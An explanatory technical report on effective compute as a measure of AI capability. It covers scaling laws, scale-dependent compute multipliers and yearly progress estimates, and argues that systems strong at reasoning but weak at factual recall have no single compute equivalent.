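# Effective compute as a measure of AI systems that reason well but recall few facts

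## What effective compute is and why unusual systems are a problem for it

Effective compute, also called effective FLOP, rates an AI system by the amount of computation that a fixed, known training method would need to match it on some test. Suppose a company trains a language model with a new technique, and the older technique would have needed three times as much computation to reach the same score. The new model's effective compute is then three times the computation the company used. Researchers use the measure to separate progress due to better methods from progress due to bigger machines, and several AI companies have written it into their safety policies.

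Researchers developed the measure on neural networks that improved fairly uniformly as they grew, and they now apply it mostly to language models trained on very large amounts of text. In those models, skills tend to improve together, so a model that recalls more facts usually solves harder problems too. It is much less clear what number to give a system with a different balance of skills, such as one that reasons well but recalls few facts.

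### Training compute and scaling laws

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. A system's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. For a language model, this total depends mainly on N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D, the number of training tokens (the words and fragments of words the model processes during training).

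*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

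In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 2.52 billion parameters on twenty tokens per parameter, or about 50 billion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives roughly 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute. Their own figure would be a little lower because they leave the vocabulary table out of the parameter count when they calculate compute. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a study of compute in AI regulation, the EU AI Act classes general-purpose models as a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, about 13,000 times the compute used for this model.

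For a given compute budget, the formula fixes only the product of N and D, so a developer can train a large model on a little data or a small model on a lot. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the compute-optimal choice as the values of N and D that give the lowest error for that budget.

All of this describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Post-training comes afterwards and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and, in recent systems, training the model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers publish much less about the compute they use for post-training, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds too little public data to estimate how fast it is growing.

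Raw compute isn't a good measure of capability because developers train models in different ways. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which does substantially better than the company's older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both were trained with the same amount of compute.

What makes a correction possible is that, for any one method, performance improves with compute in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues measured this with the loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. They found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.050, across eight orders of magnitude. At that rate each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Relations of this kind go by the name of scaling laws. A more general form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets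 out, adds a floor that no amount of compute can break through:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. Subtracting the floor and plotting both axes on logarithmic scales turns the curve into a straight line. The same book warns that the slope differs between experimental regimes and that the law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Scores on exams and other benchmarks also rise with the logarithm of compute, though *Training Compute Thresholds* cautions that they can change more suddenly than loss does.

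### How to calculate it

With such a curve in hand, the calculation has four steps:

1. Fix a reference recipe, meaning an architecture, a body of training data and a training method. Train models of several sizes with it.
2. Plot their scores on a chosen test against their training compute and fit a curve.
3. Take the new system's score on the same test and find the point on the curve with that score. The compute at that point is the new system's effective compute.
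4. Divide this by the compute that the new system actually used. The result is the compute-equivalent gain, which many papers call a compute multiplier or an efficiency gain.

*LeRoPE* is a clean example because it studies a very small change. Most current language models keep track of word order with a scheme called RoPE, which rotates parts of the model's internal signals at a set of fixed frequencies. Karypis and colleagues let the model learn those frequencies, which adds 32 parameters. As a reference, they trained the same model with ordinary RoPE at five sizes, from 52 million to 2.52 billion parameters. They joined the five results into a curve of loss against compute, then used it to find how much compute the reference recipe would need to match each modified model's loss. At the largest size it would need 3.4 per cent more, so a modified run of about 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP had an effective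 compute of about 7.9 × 10²⁰. At the smallest size the gain was closer to 7 per cent.

Even here, the answer depends on how the curve is drawn. The five model sizes are far apart, with neighbours differing in compute by a factor of ten or more. Straight lines between them would exaggerate the gain, because the true curve lies below those lines. Karypis and colleagues therefore drew their lines against the logarithm of compute, which reduces the error. The largest modified model beat every RoPE model they had trained, so they got the headline 3.4 per cent by extending the last segment slightly past the data.

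Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so when compute is estimated from loss, a slight improvement in performance can appear as a large increase in effective compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a loss 1 per cent lower corresponds to about 22 per cent more compute, and a loss 5 per cent lower to nearly three times as much.

The calculation also requires that the reference recipe be able to reach the score at some scale. Otherwise, no amount of reference compute is equivalent, and the third step has no answer. Recent technical papers include this condition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a language model's developers screened proposed changes to their training recipe. They divided the compute their baseline would need to reach the same loss by the compute actually used, a formula that applies only when the new loss is above the baseline's fitted floor. *How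 Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for models that take in both images and text, likewise defines the gain at a loss "reachable by both systems".

Epoch AI describes the ordinary case using a curve of capability against compute. A better method shifts the whole curve to the left, so that every level of capability takes less compute, and effective compute is the compute used multiplied by the size of the shift. Epoch AI adds that this assumes the old and new curves are parallel, which they often are not.

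Effective compute can also be measured with benchmark scores instead of loss. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* does this to measure the improvement from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's early model trained to reason at length before answering. It fits an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for a series of related models, then estimates how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. For early reasoning models, the estimate was around ten times as much. That figure comes from two sets of mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A test of factual knowledge would need its own curve, and there is no reason to expect it to give the same figure.

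### Where the idea came from

The method began with image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) wanted to know how much of the progress in AI came from better algorithms rather than from faster and more numerous chips. Researchers usually reported record scores and ignored the compute used to reach them. Hernandez and Brown instead held the score constant and measured how the compute needed to reach it fell.

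"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" uses AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, as its fixed point. The paper's version of AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The paper measures the compute needed to train newer image classifiers to the same accuracy, multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the compute required halved every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip performance, would have brought an elevenfold improvement over the same years.

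The rate of improvement varied by task, and for machine translation the gain was 61-fold in three years. A footnote in the paper shows that the 44-fold figure depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet needed only 62 of its 90 passes through the data to reach 78.8 per cent, almost its final accuracy. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

In the same paper, Hernandez and Brown define the effective compute of the 2018 models as the compute it would have taken to match them by scaling up the models of 2012. Scaling up here means adding compute, parameters and data and doing some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold by multiplying a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018.

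That product relies on a substitution. The factor of 25 measures how much less compute 2018 methods need to reach a 2012 level of performance, whereas the definition depends on how much compute 2012 methods would need to reach a 2018 level. Nobody could run that second experiment. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their work more speculative than the rest and thought 25 was probably too low, since the measure can miss enormous gains when a new capability first appears. They also raised a doubt in the other direction, leaving open whether the techniques that improved image recognition might bring only small gains on "certain reasoning tasks".

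*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied the approach to text. In one exercise, it finds that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, halved every 6 to 15 months. It notes that the result depends on the choice of reference performance level, and that the method works only where later models of similar ability exist and their training compute is known.

### Reasoning and factual recall

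In this report, factual recall means retrieving something the model absorbed in training, such as the year of a treaty, with little or no intermediate work. Reasoning means producing an answer through intermediate steps. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes much the same distinction in sorting 24 benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as knowledge-centric if most of its questions mainly require a model to retrieve or verify a fact, and as reasoning-centric if most require composition, inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state.

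Researchers test recall with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without looking anything up. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses two sets of these: SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 realistic questions, and EntityQuestions, which builds its questions from templates to keep awkward phrasing from interfering. To test reasoning, researchers want problems that prior knowledge does not help solve. Puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad work well because they require rule-based inference about language. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) uses some of these puzzles and adds synthetic pairs of prompts built from the same facts about countries, capitals and continents. The model can answer one prompt in each pair by direct retrieval but needs several steps of inference to answer the other.

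Most well-known tests do not separate recall from reasoning. A chemistry problem may require a model to remember a constant and then calculate with it, and a wrong answer does not show which step failed. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* describes its own labels as dominant tendencies because many of its benchmarks need both abilities. *IsoSci* (2026) similarly argues that the science tests developers cite most often, including GPQA, report an aggregate score that gives little insight into why a model succeeds or fails. It also cites Thapa and colleagues, who used a trained classifier to sort biomedical exam questions and found that only 32.8 per cent needed multi-step reasoning. Models did consistently worse on those questions, so a respectable score on a medical exam may mostly reflect recall.

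There are ways to separate reasoning from factual recall, though *IsoSci* still describes this as an open problem. It pairs problems from different sciences that have the same logical structure, so the required knowledge changes while the reasoning stays the same. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) instead holds the knowledge constant and varies the model under test. The two abilities also interact. *Thinking to Recall* compares the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves their stored knowledge unchanged. It argues that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it already holds, which would mean that even a closed-book quiz does not test memory alone.

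### Larsen's objection

The AI researcher Thomas Larsen describes this problem in a short, informal post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He credits conversations with the forecaster Eli Lifland for most of the argument. Larsen accepts the reason for having the measure, which is that two models with the same training compute can differ widely in capability after a large algorithmic improvement. But he thinks effective compute becomes even harder to define once developers move away from pretrained language models, for example by building systems that are better at reasoning and worse at knowledge retrieval. He writes that "E-FLOPs", meaning effective compute, "does not seem very adaptable". He also objects that the figure depends on the choice of benchmark and on the scale at which the models are compared, and he would rather have companies refer directly to benchmark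 scores.

Larsen makes the point about reasoning in a single line, with no example system or calculation, but the four steps above show why the problem would arise. They convert one score into one amount of compute. For models trained with the reference recipe, the choice of test hardly matters, because more compute raises recall and reasoning together and either test gives roughly the same amount of compute. A system trained in some other way may have a different balance of the two. Its reasoning score might match a reference model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and its recall score one trained with 10²³. Both results would be correct by the definition. A test that mixed the two abilities would give a figure somewhere between them, depending on how many of the questions relied on memory.

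## How the answer depends on the reference recipe and the scale

Even with the test settled, a system's effective compute also depends on the reference recipe and the amount of compute at which researchers make the comparison. These choices matter because some of the largest improvements save a different proportion of compute at different scales, although many small improvements seem to save roughly the same proportion at every scale.

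### Parallel curves and the function f(C)

A better method reaches the same performance with less compute, but a single multiplier describes the gain only if the old and new performance curves are parallel when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. With a threefold gain, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP then performs as well as a run of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the old method, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP performs as well as one of 3 × 10²⁵. If the new curve is steeper, the gap widens as compute increases, and a multiplier measured on small models will be too low for large ones.

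*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs C/f(C) compute to match the performance of the old method with compute C. If f(10²⁰) is 5, for example, the new method needs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match an old run of 10²⁰ FLOP.

The scaling laws described earlier show when f is constant. Suppose both methods have the same floor, and that the loss above the floor falls as A·C^(−a) for the old method and B·C^(−b) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for f gives:

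f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, C drops out and one multiplier holds at every scale. If b is larger, the multiplier grows with compute. It can also start below one and rise above it, so the new method is worse in small runs and better in large ones. Researchers who only test small models could then miss the improvement.

### LSTMs and Transformers

To measure f, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of small language models on the same web text. One family used the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The other two used the Transformer, which can use information from earlier tokens directly and underlies nearly all current language models. One Transformer family was modern, while the other used roughly the 2017 versions of four components, including the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule. The Transformers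 had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs covered a similar range.

The loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Moving from the LSTM to a Transformer therefore changed the slope much more than adding the four newer components did. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. With these exponents, the gain f(C) is proportional to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

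Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. There the move from LSTMs to early Transformers is worth a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data is worth another 3.7, and improvements that the team treats as independent of scale add 2.6. The product is about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the rebalancing, make up 88 per cent of that total in logarithmic terms. (The 20,000-fold gain that Epoch AI quotes comes from an earlier version of the paper and a larger compute budget.)

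The rebalancing changes how developers split compute between parameters and data, and involves no new architecture. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into more parameters, but DeepMind's later Chinchilla work showed that the split should be more even. Following the older advice wastes more compute as the budget grows. The formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix implies that switching reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at the 2023 budget and more than 40 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

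Other gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The fastest trained models with 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, but models with 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast.

A multiplier measured in one recipe may not carry over to another. When Gundlach and colleagues tested four modern Transformer components separately, the gains multiplied to 3.55-fold, but changing all four together gave a gain of 1.33-fold. Removing one part from a recipe built around it exaggerates how much that part contributed. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T.

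The 3,360-fold total is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 budget is almost five orders of magnitude larger. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. Few researchers have studied how to tune large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The study also used only one dataset, so it has no direct evidence on better data. I would put much more trust in the finding that the slopes differ than in the total.

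### One series of models, two references

When a gain depends on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the reference. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a hypothetical case, developers train one of these models each year, always with the same recipe and several times more compute than the year before.

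Gundlach and colleagues take the gain over a dense Transformer to be a constant factor of two. Relative to the dense Transformer, every model in the series therefore has twice as much effective compute as raw compute, and efficiency does not improve from year to year. The same models gain about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs. This yearly gain involves no new inventions, because it comes from the models getting larger and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM growing with size. With the fitted exponents, a fourfold yearly rise in compute is enough to increase that advantage by roughly 60 to 70 per cent a year.

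Larsen's complaint that the figure depends on the scale of the comparison applies well here. Comparisons with an old reference can keep giving large multipliers long after developers have stopped improving on their current methods. The problem is worse for a system with an unusual design, because there may be no smaller versions to show how the slope of its scaling curve compares with the reference's.

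The example gives zero only because it assumes a constant factor of two, which may be wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) argues that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones also grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage follows a power law. Its pilot model, which uses 0.85 billion parameters per token, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the gap widens with model size and training budget. Forethought reads the results of this second study as a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the two studies disagree considerably about the size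 of the advantage. If either is right, the series would show some progress against dense Transformers too, but the rate would still depend on the reference.

### When the reference curve flattens

Effective compute becomes very sensitive when the new system's score is close to the best that the reference recipe can reach. One published scaling law for Transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues rearrange to give compute directly, shows how quickly this happens:

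C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

The reference curve has a floor at a loss of 1.69. A new system with a loss of 1.99 has an effective compute of about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Lowering its loss by 0.10, to 1.89, raises its effective compute 14-fold. Lowering the loss by another 0.10, to 1.79, raises effective compute a further 90-fold, to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A third reduction of 0.10 would bring the loss to the floor, which the reference recipe cannot reach with any finite amount of compute.

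Small errors in the floor matter just as much. Gundlach and colleagues cite a re-analysis of the data behind this law that put the floor at 1.8 instead of 1.69. On that estimate, the system with a loss of 1.79 is below the floor, so it has no defined effective compute.

No method can reduce loss below the floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, but a recipe can level off well above that floor, for instance because it runs out of data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) give an example in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1 per cent of the sample, or about 14 million tokens. They then trained models of many sizes on each version, repeating the data many times where necessary.

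The unfiltered sample produced the worst models when compute was low, but with enough compute it produced the best one. That model reached a loss of 3.37, which no filtered version matched at any model size or training length tested. If a filtered version is the reference, the best unfiltered model's effective compute can't be determined from these experiments, and this would be true whether its loss were lower by 0.5 or by 0.001.

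A reference recipe's benchmark scores on some kinds of reasoning problems can stop improving as compute increases. A system that does slightly better on those problems will then have an enormous or undefined effective compute, which mostly reflects the weakness of the reference.

### Estimates of yearly progress

A quicker way to estimate effective compute is to multiply raw compute by a yearly rate of software progress, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year. This assumes the gain is the same at every scale, and the published rates vary widely.

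Researchers have mostly inferred these rates from released models. One approach is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has used to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this with scores from a composite index of benchmarks. Another is to fit a statistical model that relates capability, compute and release date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both approaches. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts instead from the falling price of running open models and removes the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

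| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold | |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | about 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | about 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
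| MIRI | about 60-fold | |

Over three years, an annual rate of 3 multiplies effective compute by 27, a rate of 10 by 1,000 and a rate of 60 by 216,000. The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up with a capability that someone has already reached, which developers can often do with little compute by training on the outputs of a stronger model.

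The data are also sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives a fivefold gain in a month, or about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. The statistical models avoid such implausible estimates but need strong assumptions. For example, Anson Ho, who worked on several of these studies, writes for Epoch AI that one of his models assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill's proposed economist-style correction suggests that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

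### How much of the gain comes from better data

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. One possible explanation is that efficiency gains grow with scale. Another is that training data improved, as Millidge (2025) argued early on in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily, rewrite or generate for the tasks they care about.

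For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected a public model recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to choose useful pages. Because loss on one body of text isn't comparable with loss on another, they scored every model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

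At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold over six years, or 1.51-fold a year, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year. The two effects were close to additive in benchmark points, but the 2025 data and recipe together cut compute only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the separate reductions would give.

This is good evidence that data mattered more than model design in small training runs, but weaker evidence about large ones. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large models can absorb much more of it. Mohri and colleagues' results support this, and they estimate that training on the full 240-trillion-token web archive could beat training on a standard filtered version of it from about 10³⁰ FLOP. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*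 (2025) finds a milder form of the effect at ordinary scales. On one collection of web text, the best filter went from keeping the top 3 per cent of documents to keeping the top 10 per cent as compute increased.

Patel and Han also think that much of the value of newer model designs comes from making very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not measure this benefit. It may also understate the value of some datasets. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText in their tests, which consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs, because OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens.

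## Why an unusual mix of skills has no single compute equivalent

A short proof shows that a system with an unusual mix of skills will get a different effective compute from each skill researchers test, even if they agree on a reference recipe and on the scale at which to compare systems.

### The reference curve

A model's scores on a reasoning test and a factual recall test give a point on a graph, with reasoning on one axis and recall on the other. This point is the model's skill profile. Models trained with the reference recipe on increasing amounts of compute lie along a curve, from small models at the bottom left to large ones at the top right, and each point on the curve corresponds to one amount of compute. More tests add more axes, but the reference models still form a single curve, because the recipe fixes everything about them except compute.

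A new system's reasoning-equivalent compute is the compute at the point on the curve with the same reasoning score. Its knowledge-equivalent compute is the compute at the point with the same recall score. If the reference's score on every test rises strictly with compute, each score corresponds to only one amount of compute. All the tests then give the system the same effective compute if and only if its profile lies on the curve.

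If the profile lies on the curve at compute C, the system has the same scores as the reference model trained with C. No other amount of compute produces those scores, so every test gives C. Conversely, if every test gives C, the system matches that reference model on each test, so it has the same profile, which lies on the curve.

A system built in some other way would land exactly on the curve only by coincidence. In practice, its distance from the curve matters more. If the system is close enough, the compute equivalents of its skills differ by less than the measurement error, and one number is enough. Most language models so far seem to be in roughly this position, since Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension approximates scores on 39 benchmarks well. The diagram of effective compute in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI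 progress* is drawn on this assumption, with only one axis for capability.

The curve does not have to be straight, and it may differ between reference recipes. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) finds that answering knowledge questions and writing code follow different scaling laws, even after correcting for differences in the training data.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute in FLOP, so x rises by 1 when compute rises tenfold. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁶ FLOP, models trained with the reference recipe score 10(x − 21) on a reasoning test and 20(x − 21) on a recall test, both marked out of 100. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP therefore scores 30 on reasoning and 60 on recall.

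A developer uses the same 10²⁴ FLOP to train a system with a new design, and it scores 50 on reasoning and 30 on recall. The reference recipe would need 10²⁶ FLOP, or 100 times as much compute, to score 50 on reasoning, but only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about a thirtieth as much, to score 30 on recall. These two compute equivalents differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

The obvious way to get one number is to combine the tests. Give reasoning a weight of w and recall a weight of 1 − w. The new system's combined score is 50w + 30(1 − w), and the reference's is (20 − 10w)(x − 21). Setting them equal gives:

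x = 21 + (3 + 2w)/(2 − w)

| Weight on reasoning | New system's combined score | Effective compute (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3.2 × 10²² | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| 0.8 | 46 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 |
| 1 | 50 | 10²⁶ | 100 |

With equal weights, the developer appears to have wasted more than half the compute. With a weight of 0.6 on reasoning, the new design makes no difference, and with 0.8 it looks like nearly a sevenfold improvement. Whether the design counts as progress therefore depends on the weights, and two researchers who agree on every score could still disagree about it. Benchmark designers often set these weights unintentionally when they choose how many questions of each kind to include.

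### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

Even the equal weights in the example favour recall. The combined test gives the amount of compute at which the new system's lead in reasoning points cancels its deficit in recall points. With equal weights, this is about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, where the reference scores 26.7 on reasoning and 53.3 on recall, which puts the new system 23.3 points ahead on reasoning and 23.3 behind on recall. This result is closer to the knowledge equivalent because the reference gains recall points twice as fast as reasoning points.

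Rearranging the formula makes this exact. The logarithms of the two skill equivalents are 26 and 22.5, and the combined result is a weighted average of them:

x = [10w × 26 + 20(1 − w) × 22.5] / [10w + 20(1 − w)]

Each skill's influence is its nominal weight multiplied by the slope of its reference curve. With equal weights (w = 0.5), recall has two-thirds of the influence. Reasoning needs a weight of two-thirds to have equal influence. At that weight, the compute-equivalent gain is about 1.8.

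Averaging the logarithms of the two equivalents directly also gives 1.8. A researcher who weights the skills equally could therefore report a loss (0.46) by averaging the scores or a gain (1.8) by averaging the equivalents. In the second method, the weights mean what they appear to mean, but someone still has to choose them.

Real curves of benchmark scores are usually S-shaped, so their slopes change with scale. If nearly all the reference models at a given scale fail a test, or nearly all pass it, its curve is almost flat there and the test has little influence. Tests on which the reference models are improving quickly have the most influence. As models grow, influence shifts from easier tests to harder ones, even if the weight assigned to each test stays the same.

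All of this also applies to equivalents measured in parameters. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective parameter size as the number of parameters that a reference model, trained on a trillion tokens, would need to match its performance. They divide this by the model's actual number of parameters to get its capability density, and find that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months.

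Xiao and colleagues test models on MMLU for knowledge, one set of logic problems, one of mathematics and two of programming. If the five count equally, a small model that reasons well but recalls little loses points on only one of them. A set with more recall questions would give it a lower density. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the growth rate of density depends on the benchmarks and reference models.

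### Results that hold for any weights

Changing the weights can move the system's overall compute equivalent only within the range from its lowest skill equivalent to its highest. A reference model trained with the lowest skill equivalent does no better than the system on any test, and one trained with the highest does no worse. If a combined score rises whenever any of its component scores rises, the system's combined score must therefore fall between those of the two reference models.

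Researchers can therefore report an interval, which in the example runs from about 3 × 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, or from 0.03 to 100 times the compute used. The interval also applies to combinations of the two scores other than weighted averages. Multiplying the scores, for instance, gives a compute-equivalent gain of 0.55, which is inside the interval.

Every value in this interval is correct for some choice of weights, so narrowing it requires a judgement about which skills matter. Adding a test can widen the interval but never narrow it, so one badly made test can set an end point. If the system does better on some test than the reference recipe could with any amount of compute, the interval has no upper end.

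Some comparisons between systems also hold for any weights. Suppose the developer's next system scores 55 on reasoning and 35 on recall. It beats the first system on both, so it ranks higher on every combined score that rises with each skill. The size of the improvement still depends on the weights, but much less than in a comparison with the reference, because the two systems have similar imbalances. On any weighted average of the two scores, the next system has between 1.8 and 3.2 times the effective compute of the first.

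When each of two systems is better than the other at some skill, their ranking depends on how the skills are weighted. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives an example from an attempt to put people and AI models on one scale. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate science questions such as GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A single index that rises with both scores can't rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest version, the index's "skilled generalist" scores 22 per cent, slightly below what guessing would give, and the best model scores 94.6 per cent.

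The Policy Lab replaced its single index with four skill scores. It also required that, on every skill, an expert in a field rank at least as high as a skilled generalist, and a committee at least as high as any one of its members. It imposed no ranking where none was obvious, such as between a top individual performer and a committee of experts.

### One improvement, several measured gains

If an improvement moved a model along the reference curve, it would have the same compute-equivalent gain on every test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that many improvements don't move models along the curve. The paper estimates the compute-equivalent gains from post-training enhancements, such as teaching a finished model to use a calculator or training it further on mathematical papers.

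They used only published results, looking for cases in which a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. For example, if a small enhanced model beats a plain one that took 20 times as much compute, the gain is more than a factor of 20. When they had scores at several scales, they sometimes fitted a line of score against the logarithm of compute and used it to estimate the gain.

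Minerva is one of the clearest examples of a model whose gain depends on the test. Google trained its PaLM language model further on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical notation when it cleaned the text. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH and OCWCourses, the two hardest of four tests, so the gain there was more than 67-fold. On the easier GSM8k and MMLU-STEM, even the 62-billion-parameter Minerva did slightly worse than the largest PaLM, so the gain was less than 9-fold. Fitted lines put the gain at 1,700 for MATH, 67 for OCWCourses and 5 for each of the other two. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these fitted figures implausibly high, so the bounds are safer to rely on. All four tests cover mathematics or science, and a test of unrelated facts might well have shown an even smaller gain.

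Retrieval, in which a model looks up similar passages in a database as it predicts text, improved results on the Wikitext103 text collection as much as a 43-fold increase in compute would, but had almost no effect on LAMBADA, another test of word prediction. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions, shows the widest spread. Its gain was equivalent to a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute when people judged which answers they preferred, but was little or nothing on many standard language benchmarks. The preference test favored InstructGPT because OpenAI had trained it to produce answers that people prefer.

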